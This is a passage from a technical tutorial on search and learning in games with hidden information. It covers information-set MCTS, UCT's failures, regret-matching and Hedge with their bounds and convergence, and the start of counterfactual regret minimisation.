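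Information-set Monte Carlo tree search takes the idea further. Daniel Whitehouse, Edward Powley and Peter Cowling were using that name by 2011, in a paper on the card game Dou Di Zhu. In the version Lisý tested, each simulation starts from a randomly chosen state that fits what the player has observed. It then moves down the tree as in ordinary MCTS, except that all histories in an information set share one table of visit counts and average results. When it reaches a new information set, the program adds a table for it, plays the game out at random, and uses the result to update every table along the path.

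In the example with two deals, this fixes the problem. After going left, the player uses the same table in both deals. Option *a* wins in one and loses in the other, so its average approaches 0, as does option *b*'s. Left is then worth 0 and right is worth 1, so the search goes right.

Arjonilla and colleagues expect information-set search to reduce strategy fusion but doubt that it will eliminate it entirely. In Lisý's version, however, every choice inside the tree comes from a shared table, so the program cannot treat two histories in the same information set differently. The remaining problem is how the program chooses from the table.

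### Why more computing time can make UCT worse

UCT compares moves by the average result each has produced when chosen. In chess, these averages settle from the bottom of the tree upwards. With hidden information, they may not settle, because the value of a move can depend on the opponent's choices elsewhere in the tree, and the simulated opponent is learning at the same time.

Suppose player one in Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces 2,000 bets during a search. In the first 1,000, the opponent never bluffs, so each call loses 2. In the next 1,000, the opponent always bluffs with the jack, so calls break even on average. Calling every time would have lost an average of 1 per bet, the same as folding. But if the program called 100 times in the first half and 10 times in the second, its average for calling is −200/110, or about −1.8. Calling looks far worse than folding, mainly because the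 program made most of its calls when the opponent wasn't bluffing.

Two other rules correct for this. Exp3 is a version of Hedge for players who see only the result of the move they chose, and regret matching has a similar version. Both divide each result by the probability of the move that produced it. A result from a move with a probability of 0.1 counts ten times, which on average makes up for the 90% of bets where the program chose another move. The running totals then estimate what each move would have earned over all 2,000 bets.

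Both rules also choose moves at random, whereas UCT is predictable except when it breaks ties. If it always breaks ties the same way, an opponent who knows the rule and the past results can work out its next move. In a guessing game with two options, that opponent would win every round, even though UCT would have won at least half of those rounds by sticking to one of the options. Two copies of UCT may also fail to reach equilibrium when they play each other, although neither is designed to exploit the other in this way. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2009 result by Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer that UCT's selection rule fails to reach equilibrium even in a game where both players move once, at the same time.

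Lisý compared the three rules in two larger games. In Goofspiel, each player secretly bids a card from their hand in every round, and the higher card wins a prize card. In the version he used, players learn who won each round but not what the opponent bid. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe is noughts and crosses in which players can't see the opponent's marks and only find out that a square is taken when they try it. To measure exploitability, he used six cards in Goofspiel and made both players start with the centre square in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. The figures below are the sum of both players' exploitability, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

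In Goofspiel, UCT improved quickly and reached its lowest exploitability, 0.39, after 25 seconds, but then got worse. Regret matching started more slowly but reached 0.27 after 500 seconds, compared with 0.41 for Exp3. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, UCT reached 0.27 and started to get worse after about 10 seconds, while regret matching reached 0.13 after half an hour. Exp3 also got worse briefly at the beginning, so only regret matching improved steadily. None of the rules got below 0.1 in either game, even after about 100 million simulations.

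In matches, Exp3 and regret matching both did better than UCT, though often not by much. With 0.1 seconds per move in six-card Goofspiel, Exp3 won 74.5% of games against UCT when Exp3 had the first seat, and UCT won 55.6% when UCT had it. Exp3 had the best match results in this game, although regret matching was less exploitable. Regret matching might have done better than Exp3 against an opponent who had studied Exp3's weaknesses.

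When UCT played Goofspiel against itself, the first seat won 62.9% of the time, although neither seat should have an advantage because both players bid at the same time. The game tree has to list one player's bid first and hide it from the other, so the second player has larger information sets. During a match, UCT samples uniformly from its current information set and ignores what the opponent's earlier choices suggest, which does more harm when the set is larger.

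*Smooth UCT Search in Computer Poker* (Heinrich and Silver, 2015) proposed a smaller change to UCT. Simulated players sometimes choose moves from their own average strategy so far instead of following the UCT rule. Each player then learns against something closer to the opponent's average play, which changes more slowly than the opponent's latest choices. This resembles fictitious play, an older method in which each player repeatedly finds a best response to the other's average strategy. In Kuhn poker and Leduc, a slightly larger game with a six-card deck, Smooth UCT approached an equilibrium while ordinary UCT moved away from it. The resemblance to fictitious play helps explain this result but doesn't prove convergence.

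### A guarantee for simultaneous moves

There is a proof for games in which the opponent's current move is the only thing hidden. Ordinary Goofspiel is an example, since both players reveal their bids at the end of each round. They then know the full position, so the rest of the game has a definite value. A program could solve the last round as a small table of payoffs, like rock-paper-scissors, put its value into the round before, and continue back to the start. Payoffs in unreachable parts of the game don't affect the answer.

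Lisý and colleagues proved in 2013 that MCTS also works in these games if its selection rule meets two conditions. The rule must keep average regret below some small ε in the long run against any opponent, and it must keep trying every combination of moves. Regret matching and Exp3 both meet these conditions. With such a rule, the average strategies eventually come within about 2*D*²ε of an equilibrium, where *D* is the maximum depth of the game and payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

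The proof works upwards from the last round. Two players with low regret come close to equilibrium there, so the average result is close to the true value. In the round above, they are playing a table of payoffs with small errors, and the errors add up from level to level. The resulting bound is loose. With five rounds and ε = 0.01, it allows an error of 0.5, half the range of payoffs. Actual results were much better, even in the games that gave regret matching the most trouble, which the researchers found by searching all two-round games with two moves per player and payoffs of 0, 0.5 or 1. Exploitability in these games fell to between about 0.01 and 0.04 after a million simulations, and what remained came from the 5% of moves that the program made purely to explore.

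The proof requires each position to pass its average result up the tree, whereas ordinary MCTS passes up only the latest result. Kovařík and Lisý (2017), in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, showed with an example that this difference can matter. Player one can stop and receive 0, or continue to a guessing game that pays 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The guessing game is worth 1/2, so player one should always continue. Suppose the players fall into the following cycle, in which the results of the guessing game alternate between 1 and 0.

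| Round | Player one's move | Payoff received | Payoff the search records for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Continue | 0 | 0 |

After the win in round 1, the next result in the guessing game is a loss. It remains the next result while player one stops in rounds 2 and 3, so a loss counts as the result of continuing in three of the four rounds. Continuing therefore appears to be worth 1/4, which is what player one already earns, so player one has no regret and no reason to change. Neither player has regret in the guessing game either, since each uses both options equally often.

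Selection rules can be built that follow this cycle and still have no regret against any opponent, because they check at random for deviations and switch to a safe rule if they find one. Low regret at every decision therefore does not guarantee that ordinary MCTS reaches equilibrium. Passing the average up the tree solves the problem, because the guessing game's average approaches 1/2 regardless of when player one visits it. In experiments, Exp3 and regret matching never fell into such cycles, and the ordinary version reached equilibrium somewhat faster than the averaged one.

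This guarantee does not apply when information stays hidden for longer. Kovařík and Lisý note that the known result for those games requires low regret measured in counterfactual values, which weight each payoff by the probability that the other players' moves and chance lead to it. MCTS uses the results it observes without that weighting.

Within its limits, the guarantee is useful for more than card games. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) combines regret matching with the approach of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The search uses regret matching at each position and passes averages up the tree, while neural networks supply initial regrets and estimate the value of positions at the depth limit. The search has the same convergence guarantee as the number of simulations grows, but for the finite-depth game whose final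 payoffs are the networks' estimates. A separate bound for the training process applies only if the training positions come from a fixed distribution, and in the experiments they came from self-play.

They tested it on a pursuit game between two vehicles and on a game in which one satellite tries to keep another in view. With 50 simulations per move, adding the value network to the search improved the average result in the pursuit game by 0.60, and the initial regrets improved it by about another 0.05. In a smaller version where they could measure the distance from equilibrium, accurate initial regrets reduced that distance from 0.251 to 0.150. When the errors in those regrets reached 0.2, using them made the result worse.

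### Strong play without a guarantee

Other researchers continue to develop tree search for games where no such proof applies. *MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) adapts AlphaZero to Phantom Go and Dark Hex, in which players can't see the opponent's stones. An earlier program, AlphaZe\*\*, ran a separate search for each guess at the hidden stones and averaged the resulting strategies. MAPLE samples five possible boards and searches them all in one tree. At the edge of the tree, a neural network evaluates each sampled board on which the moves so far are legal, and the program averages the results. Each simulation needs at most five evaluations, whereas ordinary information-set search with a network would need one at every step down the tree.

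MAPLE also uses a second network to pick the five most plausible boards out of 50 candidates. After training, it was 291 Elo points stronger than AlphaZe\*\* in 9×9 Phantom Go. Against a common pool of opponents, its win rate was 88%, compared with 59% for AlphaZe\*\*. In 11×11 Dark Hex, it was 136 points stronger, and the win rates were 82% and 68%.

The shared tree accounts for only part of this. With five boards chosen at random, MAPLE was still 146 points ahead of AlphaZe\*\* in Phantom Go, but 54 points behind it in Dark Hex, where the larger board leaves more possibilities. The opponents were all earlier versions of the three programs in the comparison, and Li and colleagues did not measure exploitability. They also leave for future work how much strategy fusion the shared tree removes. The results are good evidence that MAPLE can beat similar programs, but they don't show how it would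 do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

### How to tell that a game will punish tree search

Some of the warning signs are easy to measure before building anything elaborate. To estimate leaf correlation, Long and colleagues play random games until every available move would end the game, then check whether those moves all give the same result. If the results often differ, as in Kuhn poker, determinization is risky. The same random games show how quickly hidden information is revealed, measured by how fast the number of possible deals falls from one of a player's turns to the next. In poker, betting does not rule out any deals, so a program that guesses the cards has as much to guess on the last round of betting as on the first.

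Determinization may also do poorly in games where players often learn things that their opponents don't, such as Dark Chess. In these games, it's worth testing whether a search that delays revealing the hidden information beats plain PIMC. The direct check for strategy fusion is to compare the moves the search picks at one later information set across many sampled deals. If the moves differ and the choice affects the result, the search's estimate depends on information that the player won't have.

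Whether information-set search is suitable depends mainly on whether good play has to be unpredictable. A small version of the game, with fewer cards or a smaller board, can usually show this. One can solve it exactly to see whether the equilibrium mixes between moves at important decisions, then run the search for increasing lengths of time and calculate its exploitability at each. The test should run for at least as many simulations as the program will use in play, because in Lisý's Goofspiel experiment, a test that stopped after 25 seconds would have shown UCT improving throughout.

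## Learning one repeated decision with Hedge or regret matching

Regret matching and Exp3, which beat UCT in Lisý's experiments, were designed for the simpler problem of a single decision that a player faces many times against an opponent who may adapt. Both have a guarantee that holds whatever the opponent does. If both players of a zero-sum game follow rules like these, their average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium, though their strategies in individual rounds often don't.

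### Measuring regret

In each round $t$, the player chooses a probability $p_t(a)$ for each of $N$ actions. The opponent then moves, perhaps knowing these probabilities, and the player learns the payoff $u_t(a)$ that each action would have earned. After $T$ rounds, the player's external regret is

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a p_t(a)\,u_t(a).$$

The first term is what the best single action would have earned if the player had used it in every round. The second is what the player's own strategies earned on average. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and an opponent plays rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice. Always playing paper would have earned 6.5, more than rock or scissors. A player who earned 5.2 has a regret of 1.3.

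A rule has no external regret if $R_T/T$ falls to zero or below in the long run against every opponent. James Hannan found the first such rule in 1957, so Kovařík and Lisý call the property Hannan consistency.

Having no regret is a modest standard. If the opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, every fixed action averages ½, so a player who mixes evenly has no regret despite missing an easy pattern. The definition also holds the opponent's moves fixed, although a real opponent might have responded differently to a player who always chose paper.

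Always playing the action that has earned the most so far fails to meet even this standard, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict every move. UCT has the same weakness. Hedge and regret matching avoid it by randomising.

### Hedge

The name Hedge comes from Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. The rule keeps a running total $U(a)$ of what each action would have earned, starting from zero. It works as follows:

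1. Play each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\eta\,U(a))$, where $\eta$ is a positive number called the step size.
2. Observe what every action would have earned in this round, and add these payoffs to the totals.
3. Repeat with the new totals.

With $\eta = 0.03$, an action whose total is 10 points ahead of another's is about 1.35 times as likely to be played, and one that is 100 points ahead is about 20 times as likely. With a very large step size, Hedge predictably plays the action with the highest total so far. With a step size close to zero, the player hardly learns.

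For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hedge's regret satisfies

$$R_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8},$$

and the best choice, $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, gives

$$R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

The proof, which Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi give in their textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* (2006), follows the sum of the weights, $W_t = \sum_a \exp(\eta\,U_t(a))$. This starts at $N$, because every total is zero. In each round it grows by a factor of $\sum_a p_t(a)\exp(\eta\,u_t(a))$. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding shows that this factor is at most $\exp(\eta g_t + \eta^2/8)$, where $g_t$ is the player's own expected payoff in that round. If $G$ is the sum of these payoffs, then

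$$\ln W_T \le \ln N + \eta G + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

$W_T$ is also at least the weight of the best action, so $\ln W_T \ge \eta \max_a U_T(a)$. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by $\eta$ gives the bound. Intuitively, the total weight can grow quickly only if the player also receives high utility.

With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the best step size is about 0.03 and the total regret is at most about 74, or 0.0074 per round. Cutting the regret per round tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no rule can improve on this bound in general.

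This choice of $\eta$ requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. A player who doesn't know it can use $\eta_t = \sqrt{8\ln N/t}$ in round $t$, which roughly doubles the bound, to about 149 in this example. If payoffs run from 0 to 100, the step size has to be a hundred times smaller to produce the same play.

### Regret matching

Regret matching needs no step size. It appears in Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), as a simpler companion to the paper's main procedure. The player keeps a regret for each action,

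$$R_t(a) = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\bigl(u_s(a) - g_s\bigr),$$

which is how much more the action would have earned than the player did. In the next round, the player ignores actions whose regret is negative or zero and chooses among the rest in proportion to their regrets. If the regrets of three actions are 6, 2 and −5, the player uses them with probabilities ¾, ¼ and 0. If no regret is positive, any choice will do, and programs usually mix evenly.

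For payoffs between 0 and 1, this rule guarantees

$$R_T \le \sqrt{TN}.$$

The proof bounds the sum of the squared positive regrets. When the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, the new round's regrets, each multiplied by the old positive regret of the same action, add up to zero. The sum of squares therefore grows by at most the sum of the squared new regrets, which is at most $N$ per round. After $T$ rounds the sum of squares is at most $TN$, so no single regret can exceed $\sqrt{TN}$.

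With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 173 for regret matching and 74 for Hedge. With 1,000 actions, the bounds are about 3,162 and 186. Hedge therefore has a much better guarantee when there are many actions, while regret matching's bound of 0.32 per round is nearly useless.

Regret matching has practical advantages that the bounds don't show. Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 multiplies all the regrets by 100 and leaves the strategy unchanged, so the user doesn't need to know the range of payoffs. Regret matching also stops giving bad actions any probability, while Hedge always gives them some. Most poker decisions involve only a few actions, so the gap between the two algorithms' bounds is small.

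These advantages matter more when a method runs a separate learner at every information set, as counterfactual regret minimisation does, because payoff ranges can differ greatly between information sets and tuning a step size for each would be awkward. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, cite experiments in which solvers based on regret matching did substantially better than ones based on relatives of Hedge with stronger theoretical guarantees. Regret matching is therefore the sensible default for solving games, though Hedge is worth considering when a decision has hundreds of options.

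### When the player sees only one payoff

Both rules assume the player learns what every action would have earned. A program that knows the game can often calculate this, but a player who samples one move at a time sees only the result of that move.

Exp3 runs Hedge on estimated payoffs, since the learner observes only the payoff of the action it chose. The estimate is the observed payoff divided by $p_t(a)$ for the chosen action $a$, and zero for every other action. The standard version also plays a uniformly random action in a small fraction of rounds, which keeps $p_t(a)$ from becoming so small that dividing by it produces very large estimates.

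The estimates are noisy, because a rarely chosen action usually receives an estimate of zero and occasionally a very large one. Exp3's regret therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$ instead of Hedge's $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, so the number of actions matters far more. Hart and Mas-Colell describe a similar adjustment for their procedure.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose two players play a zero-sum game for $T$ rounds, and each ends with an average regret of at most ε. Let $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ be their average strategies, found by averaging each player's action probabilities over the rounds. Let $\bar u$ be player one's average payoff.

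Player one's low regret means that no fixed strategy would have earned more than $\bar u + \varepsilon$ against the opponent's moves. Facing player two's strategies one after another earns the same, on average, as facing their average every time. So for every strategy $\sigma_1$,

$$u_1(\sigma_1, \bar\sigma_2) \le \bar u + \varepsilon.$$

Player two's low regret gives the matching statement that for every $\sigma_2$,

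$$u_1(\bar\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \ge \bar u - \varepsilon.$$

Putting $\sigma_2 = \bar\sigma_2$ in the second line shows that $\bar u \le u_1(\bar\sigma_1,\bar\sigma_2) + \varepsilon$. Substituting this into the first gives

$$u_1(\sigma_1, \bar\sigma_2) \le u_1(\bar\sigma_1, \bar\sigma_2) + 2\varepsilon.$$

Player one therefore cannot gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies, and the same argument works for player two. The average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium.

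The first two inequalities also show that the players' exploitabilities add up to at most 2ε. For a single repeated decision, their total equals the sum of the two average regrets. A program can therefore use the regrets to measure how far its average strategies are from equilibrium, without calculating a best response. If both players use Hedge for 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, scored from 0 to 1, their exploitabilities add up to at most about 0.015.

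The argument works only when one player's gain is the other's loss, because it uses the same $\bar u$ for both. In other games, low regret guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium, and *When Are We Near Nash?* (Li and Huang, 2026) shows that the regrets have to be corrected before they measure the distance from a Nash equilibrium.

Only one player has to learn gradually. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) run Hedge against an opponent who plays a best response in every round. Such an opponent never has positive regret, so the learner's average strategy still approaches an equilibrium strategy. They use this to give a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem. They also show that a Hedge player's average payoff falls below the value of the game by at most the average regret, and it may be much higher against a weak opponent.

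### Ten rounds by hand

The Matching Pennies variant of Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm is small enough to follow by hand. Player one earns 1 for a match on heads, 2 for a match on tails and nothing for a mismatch. In equilibrium, both players choose heads two thirds of the time, and player one earns 2/3 per round on average. In this example, both players update at the same time and see each other's probabilities after every round.

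Under regret matching, both players begin with an even mix of heads and tails. In round 1, heads would have earned player one 0.5 and tails 1, while the mix earned 0.75. Player one's regrets are −0.25 for heads and 0.25 for tails, so player one switches completely to tails. Player two's regrets are the reverse, so player two switches to heads. In round 2, player one earns nothing and would have earned 1 with heads. Player one's total regrets become 0.75 for heads and 0.25 for tails, so player one plays heads three quarters of the time in round 3.

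Hedge changes the probabilities more smoothly. With $\eta = 1$, player one's weights after round 1 are $e^{0.5}$ for heads and $e^{1}$ for tails, which gives heads a probability of 0.38. Player two's weights are $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-1}$, which gives heads 0.62. The table shows the probability of heads in each round.

| Round | Regret matching: player one | Regret matching: player two | Hedge: player one | Hedge: player two |
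|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Under regret matching, player one's largest regret after ten rounds is 2.59 and player two's is 1.20. Their sum divided by ten is 0.38, which is also the sum of the exploitabilities of the two average strategies. For Hedge, this sum is 0.17. Ten rounds with one step size don't show that Hedge is the better rule. If the payoffs were in cents instead of dollars, regret matching would produce the same table, but Hedge with $\eta = 1$ would play tails almost with certainty in round 2.

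### Why the average matters

In round 9 under regret matching, player two plays tails with probability 1. An opponent who knew this could earn 2 per round, three times the value of the game. Player two's average strategy, which plays heads with probability 0.57, would concede only 0.86 per round to such an opponent. The strategies overshoot because each player keeps responding to the other's past play.

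Playing more rounds doesn't fix this. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that if a game has an equilibrium that uses every action, Hedge moves away from it towards strategies that leave some actions almost unused, even if the step size shrinks over time. They measured the distance from equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions. In the table, this divergence rises for Hedge from 0.11 in round 1 to 0.74 in round 10. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved the drift for constant step sizes.

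This happens partly because each player's change depends on the other's current strategy, which moves the pair of strategies around the equilibrium instead of towards it. If the steps were infinitely small, the pair would keep circling. Panayotis Mertikopoulos, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that, under a broad class of no-regret rules in continuous time, the strategies repeatedly return close to where they started. A step of finite size follows a straight line instead of the curve, so it ends slightly further from the equilibrium.

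All of this is consistent with the guarantee, because errors on opposite sides of the equilibrium offset each other in the average. A program that stops after round $T$ should therefore normally output the average strategy rather than the latest one.

### Making the last round converge

Averaging in a large game requires the program to store and update a second copy of the strategy, and poor early rounds affect the average for a long time. Researchers have therefore looked for rules whose latest strategy also approaches equilibrium, a property called last-iterate convergence. A weaker property, best-iterate convergence, requires only that the strategy from some round so far has come close to equilibrium, so the program has to identify that round before it can use the strategy.

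Optimistic Hedge is Hedge with the most recent payoffs counted twice, as a forecast that the next round will resemble the last. This reduces some of the overshooting. In the Matching Pennies variant with $\eta = 0.15$, a calculation for strategies close to equilibrium shows that their distance from it grows by about 0.5% per round under ordinary Hedge and shrinks by about 0.5% under Optimistic Hedge.

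Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that optimistic Hedge converges in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, removed that condition and extended the result to a wider class of smooth problems, for a small enough constant step size. ChatGPT helped find the key step, which deals with actions whose probabilities approach zero.

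Optimism also makes the exploitability of Hedge's average strategies fall faster, in proportion to $1/T$ rather than $1/\sqrt{T}$. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) cites an example by Chen and Peng, with two actions per player, in which ordinary Hedge's regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the slower rate is not just a weakness of the proof.

However many rounds optimistic Hedge runs, there is a game with two actions per player in which its latest strategies are still far from equilibrium. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, trace this to equilibria that use some action very rarely. Play then spends many rounds near strategies that almost never use that action, where even a large change in the totals barely changes the probabilities. They proved that the slowdown is exponential in $1/\delta$, where $\delta$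 is the smallest probability in the equilibrium.

They show that with two actions per player, the exploitability of the best round falls at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$ in every game. No such rate holds for the distance between the strategies and the equilibrium, so a strategy can be hard to exploit while its probabilities are still far from equilibrium. Only the first result matters if the goal is low exploitability.

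*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general method for turning a good average strategy into a good last-round strategy. Each player plays the running average of the strategies its underlying rule produces. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, each player can recover by subtraction the payoffs the rule would have observed, and the rule continues as before. The latest strategy played is then the average, so it has the same guarantee.

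Regularised versions add a reward for randomness, like the entropy bonus in the game with branches A and B, or a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. This pulls play inwards and can make the last round's strategy converge quickly, but to the equilibrium of the altered game. To reach the original equilibrium, a program has to reduce the bonus or update the reference over time, and the proven convergence rates for doing so are slower.

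A common variant of regret matching, regret matching⁺, resets negative regrets to zero after every round so that an action can recover quickly when it starts to do well. Its predictive version also counts the latest regrets twice, much like optimistic Hedge. Li and Huang (2026) report in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* that under both variants, the players' strategies in the latest round can fail to converge, even in a game with three actions per player. Earlier researchers had fixed this with smoothing and periodic restarts.

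A version from *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) avoids restarts and still needs no step size. It never lets the overall size of the regrets shrink, and this size determines how strongly new payoffs affect the strategy. Li and Huang proved that the size eventually stops growing, so the effective step settles, and that each round's strategies converge to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum game of one simultaneous decision. Near a unique equilibrium, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round if the final step is small enough. They could determine the final step numerically in 184 of the 216 random games they tested. All 184 met this condition, and the predicted speed closely matched the measured one.

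This version evaluates payoffs twice in each round, first at a trial strategy and then at the one it uses. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) studies a form that needs only one evaluation per round.

The order of updates can also determine whether the last round converges. In most practical solvers, the players update in turn, so the second player responds to the first player's new strategy instead of the old one. Nguyen and colleagues studied predictive regret matching⁺ with the forecast halved. With alternating updates, the exploitability of the average strategy falls in proportion to $1/T$, that of the best round falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the last round converges to a single equilibrium. They also constructed a game in which the same rule, started from the same strategies, never settles near equilibrium if the players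 update simultaneously. Many of the fastest solvers use the full forecast with alternating updates, but no general proof exists for the average, the best round or the last round in that case, even for a single repeated decision.

The proofs for these regret-matching variants cover one simultaneous decision, not a whole game tree. In larger test games, the latest strategy is sometimes much closer to equilibrium than the average, so the exploitability of both is worth measuring when feasible. Otherwise, the average from a rule with a proven regret bound is the safer choice.

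## Solving the whole game with counterfactual regret

Hedge and regret matching learn to make a single repeated decision. A whole game becomes a single decision if, before the deal, each player chooses a complete plan with one action for every information set. Hedge can treat each plan as an action, and its guarantee then covers the entire game.

This is impractical as first written because there are too many plans. Player one in Kuhn poker has only 64, but a player with 100 information sets and two actions at each would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Each additional information set doubles the number. Some plans are duplicates, since a player who bets with the queen never has to answer a bet with it. Removing the duplicates leaves player one with 27 plans, but the reduced number can still grow exponentially, as Lanctot (2013) notes in *Monte Carlo Sampling and Regret Minimization for Equilibrium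 Computation and Decision-Making*.

Hedge's regret bound grows slowly with the number of plans because it depends only on that number's logarithm. With 2¹⁰⁰ plans and payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.06 per round. But Hedge is impractical with that many plans because it stores a weight for each one and updates every weight in every round.

Linear programming avoids the list of plans by using one variable for each action at each information set. It gives an exact equilibrium, and Lanctot reports that it works well for games with a few thousand information sets, but even the best solvers struggle with millions, partly because the memory they need can grow with the product of the two players' numbers of choices. Linear programming is still a good way to get a reference solution for a small game.

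*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which works on much larger games. CFR runs a separate learner at every information set, and each learner chooses only among the actions available there. The difficult part is deciding what payoffs to give the learners so that low regret at each one adds up to low regret in the whole game.

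### Counterfactual value and regret

The probability of reaching a history $h$ is the product of the probabilities of all the moves that lead to it, and it splits into two factors. Player $i$'s own reach, $\pi_i(h)$, is the product of the probabilities of player $i$'s moves. The others' reach, $\pi_{-i}(h)$, is the product of the probabilities of the opponent's moves and the chance moves.

The counterfactual value of an information set $I$ is the expected payoff there, weighted by the others' reach only. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, give a formula equivalent to

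$$v_i(\sigma, I) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}^{\sigma}(h) \sum_{z} \pi^{\sigma}(h,z)\,u_i(z),$$

where $z$ runs over the leaves below $h$ and $\pi^\sigma(h,z)$ is the probability of getting from $h$ to $z$ when everyone follows $\sigma$. If $\sigma_{I\to a}$ is the same strategy except that the player always chooses $a$ at $I$, the counterfactual regret for $a$ after $T$ rounds is

$$R^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(v_i(\sigma^t_{I\to a}, I) - v_i(\sigma^t, I)\bigr).$$

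Some papers, including the original, divide the value by the total reach of the information set, then multiply by that reach when they calculate regret. This gives the same regrets, except for a factor of $T$ in papers that use averages instead of totals.

Take player one in Kuhn poker with the queen, after a check and a bet. Chance deals queen against jack one time in six, and queen against king one time in six. If player two always bets with the king and bets with the jack with probability β, the others' reach is β/6 for the history with the jack and 1/6 for the history with the king. The counterfactual values of the two actions are

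$$\text{call: } 2\cdot\frac{\beta}{6} - 2\cdot\frac16 = -\frac{1-\beta}{3}, \qquad \text{fold: } -\frac{1+\beta}{6}.$$

With β = 1/3, calling and folding are both worth −2/9, so player one is indifferent, as in equilibrium. If player two never bluffs, calling is worth −1/3 and folding −1/6. If player one then calls half the time, they get −1/4, so this round adds 1/12 to the regret for folding and subtracts 1/12 from the regret for calling.

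### Whose moves count

These figures do not include how often player one checks with the queen. If CFR multiplied regret by the player's own reach, a player one who always bet with the queen would record no regret for decisions after a check, so their response to a bet there would never improve. Checking might then look bad only because player one responds badly to the bet that follows, and nothing in the learning process would correct this.

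The others' reach has to stay for two reasons. Within an information set, it supplies the belief about the hidden cards by counting the jack β times as much as the king. Across rounds, it gives more weight to those in which the decision comes up more often.

The second effect can change which action is better. Suppose player two never bluffs for 1,000 rounds and then always bluffs with the jack for 1,000 rounds. The counterfactual values add up to about −333 for calling and −500 for folding, so calling is better. Taking the average payoff per bet in each round and weighting the rounds equally would give −1 for both actions. The results differ because player one faces twice as many bets in the second half, when calling is better.

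### Why local regrets are enough

Player $i$'s total regret compares the player's results with the best complete strategy for the whole game:

$$R_i^T = \max_{\sigma_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}^t) - u_i(\sigma^t)\bigr).$$

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this is at most the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets,

$$R_i^T \le \sum_{I} \max\Bigl(0,\ \max_a R^T(I,a)\Bigr),$$

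where the sum covers all of player $i$'s information sets. If every local learner has low regret, the player has low regret in the whole game.

Player one's queen shows why the regrets add up. Suppose that always checking with the queen, and otherwise playing as before, would have earned 3 chips more over all rounds so far, and that always calling after a check and a bet has a counterfactual regret of 2. Then the plan "check, then call" would have earned 3 + 2 = 5 chips more. A player who follows this plan always checks, so only chance and the opponent determine how often they face a bet. Counterfactual regret is also weighted only by chance and the opponent's play, so the two numbers can be added. If player one had checked in only a tenth of the rounds, weighting by player one's own reach could have given a regret of 0.2 instead of 2, and the sum would have been too small.

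The general proof, which Zinkevich and colleagues give in the technical report version of the paper, works upwards from the end of the game. It defines the full regret at an information set as what the player could have gained by changing their strategy there and at every later decision. This is at most the local regret plus the positive full regrets at the player's next information sets:

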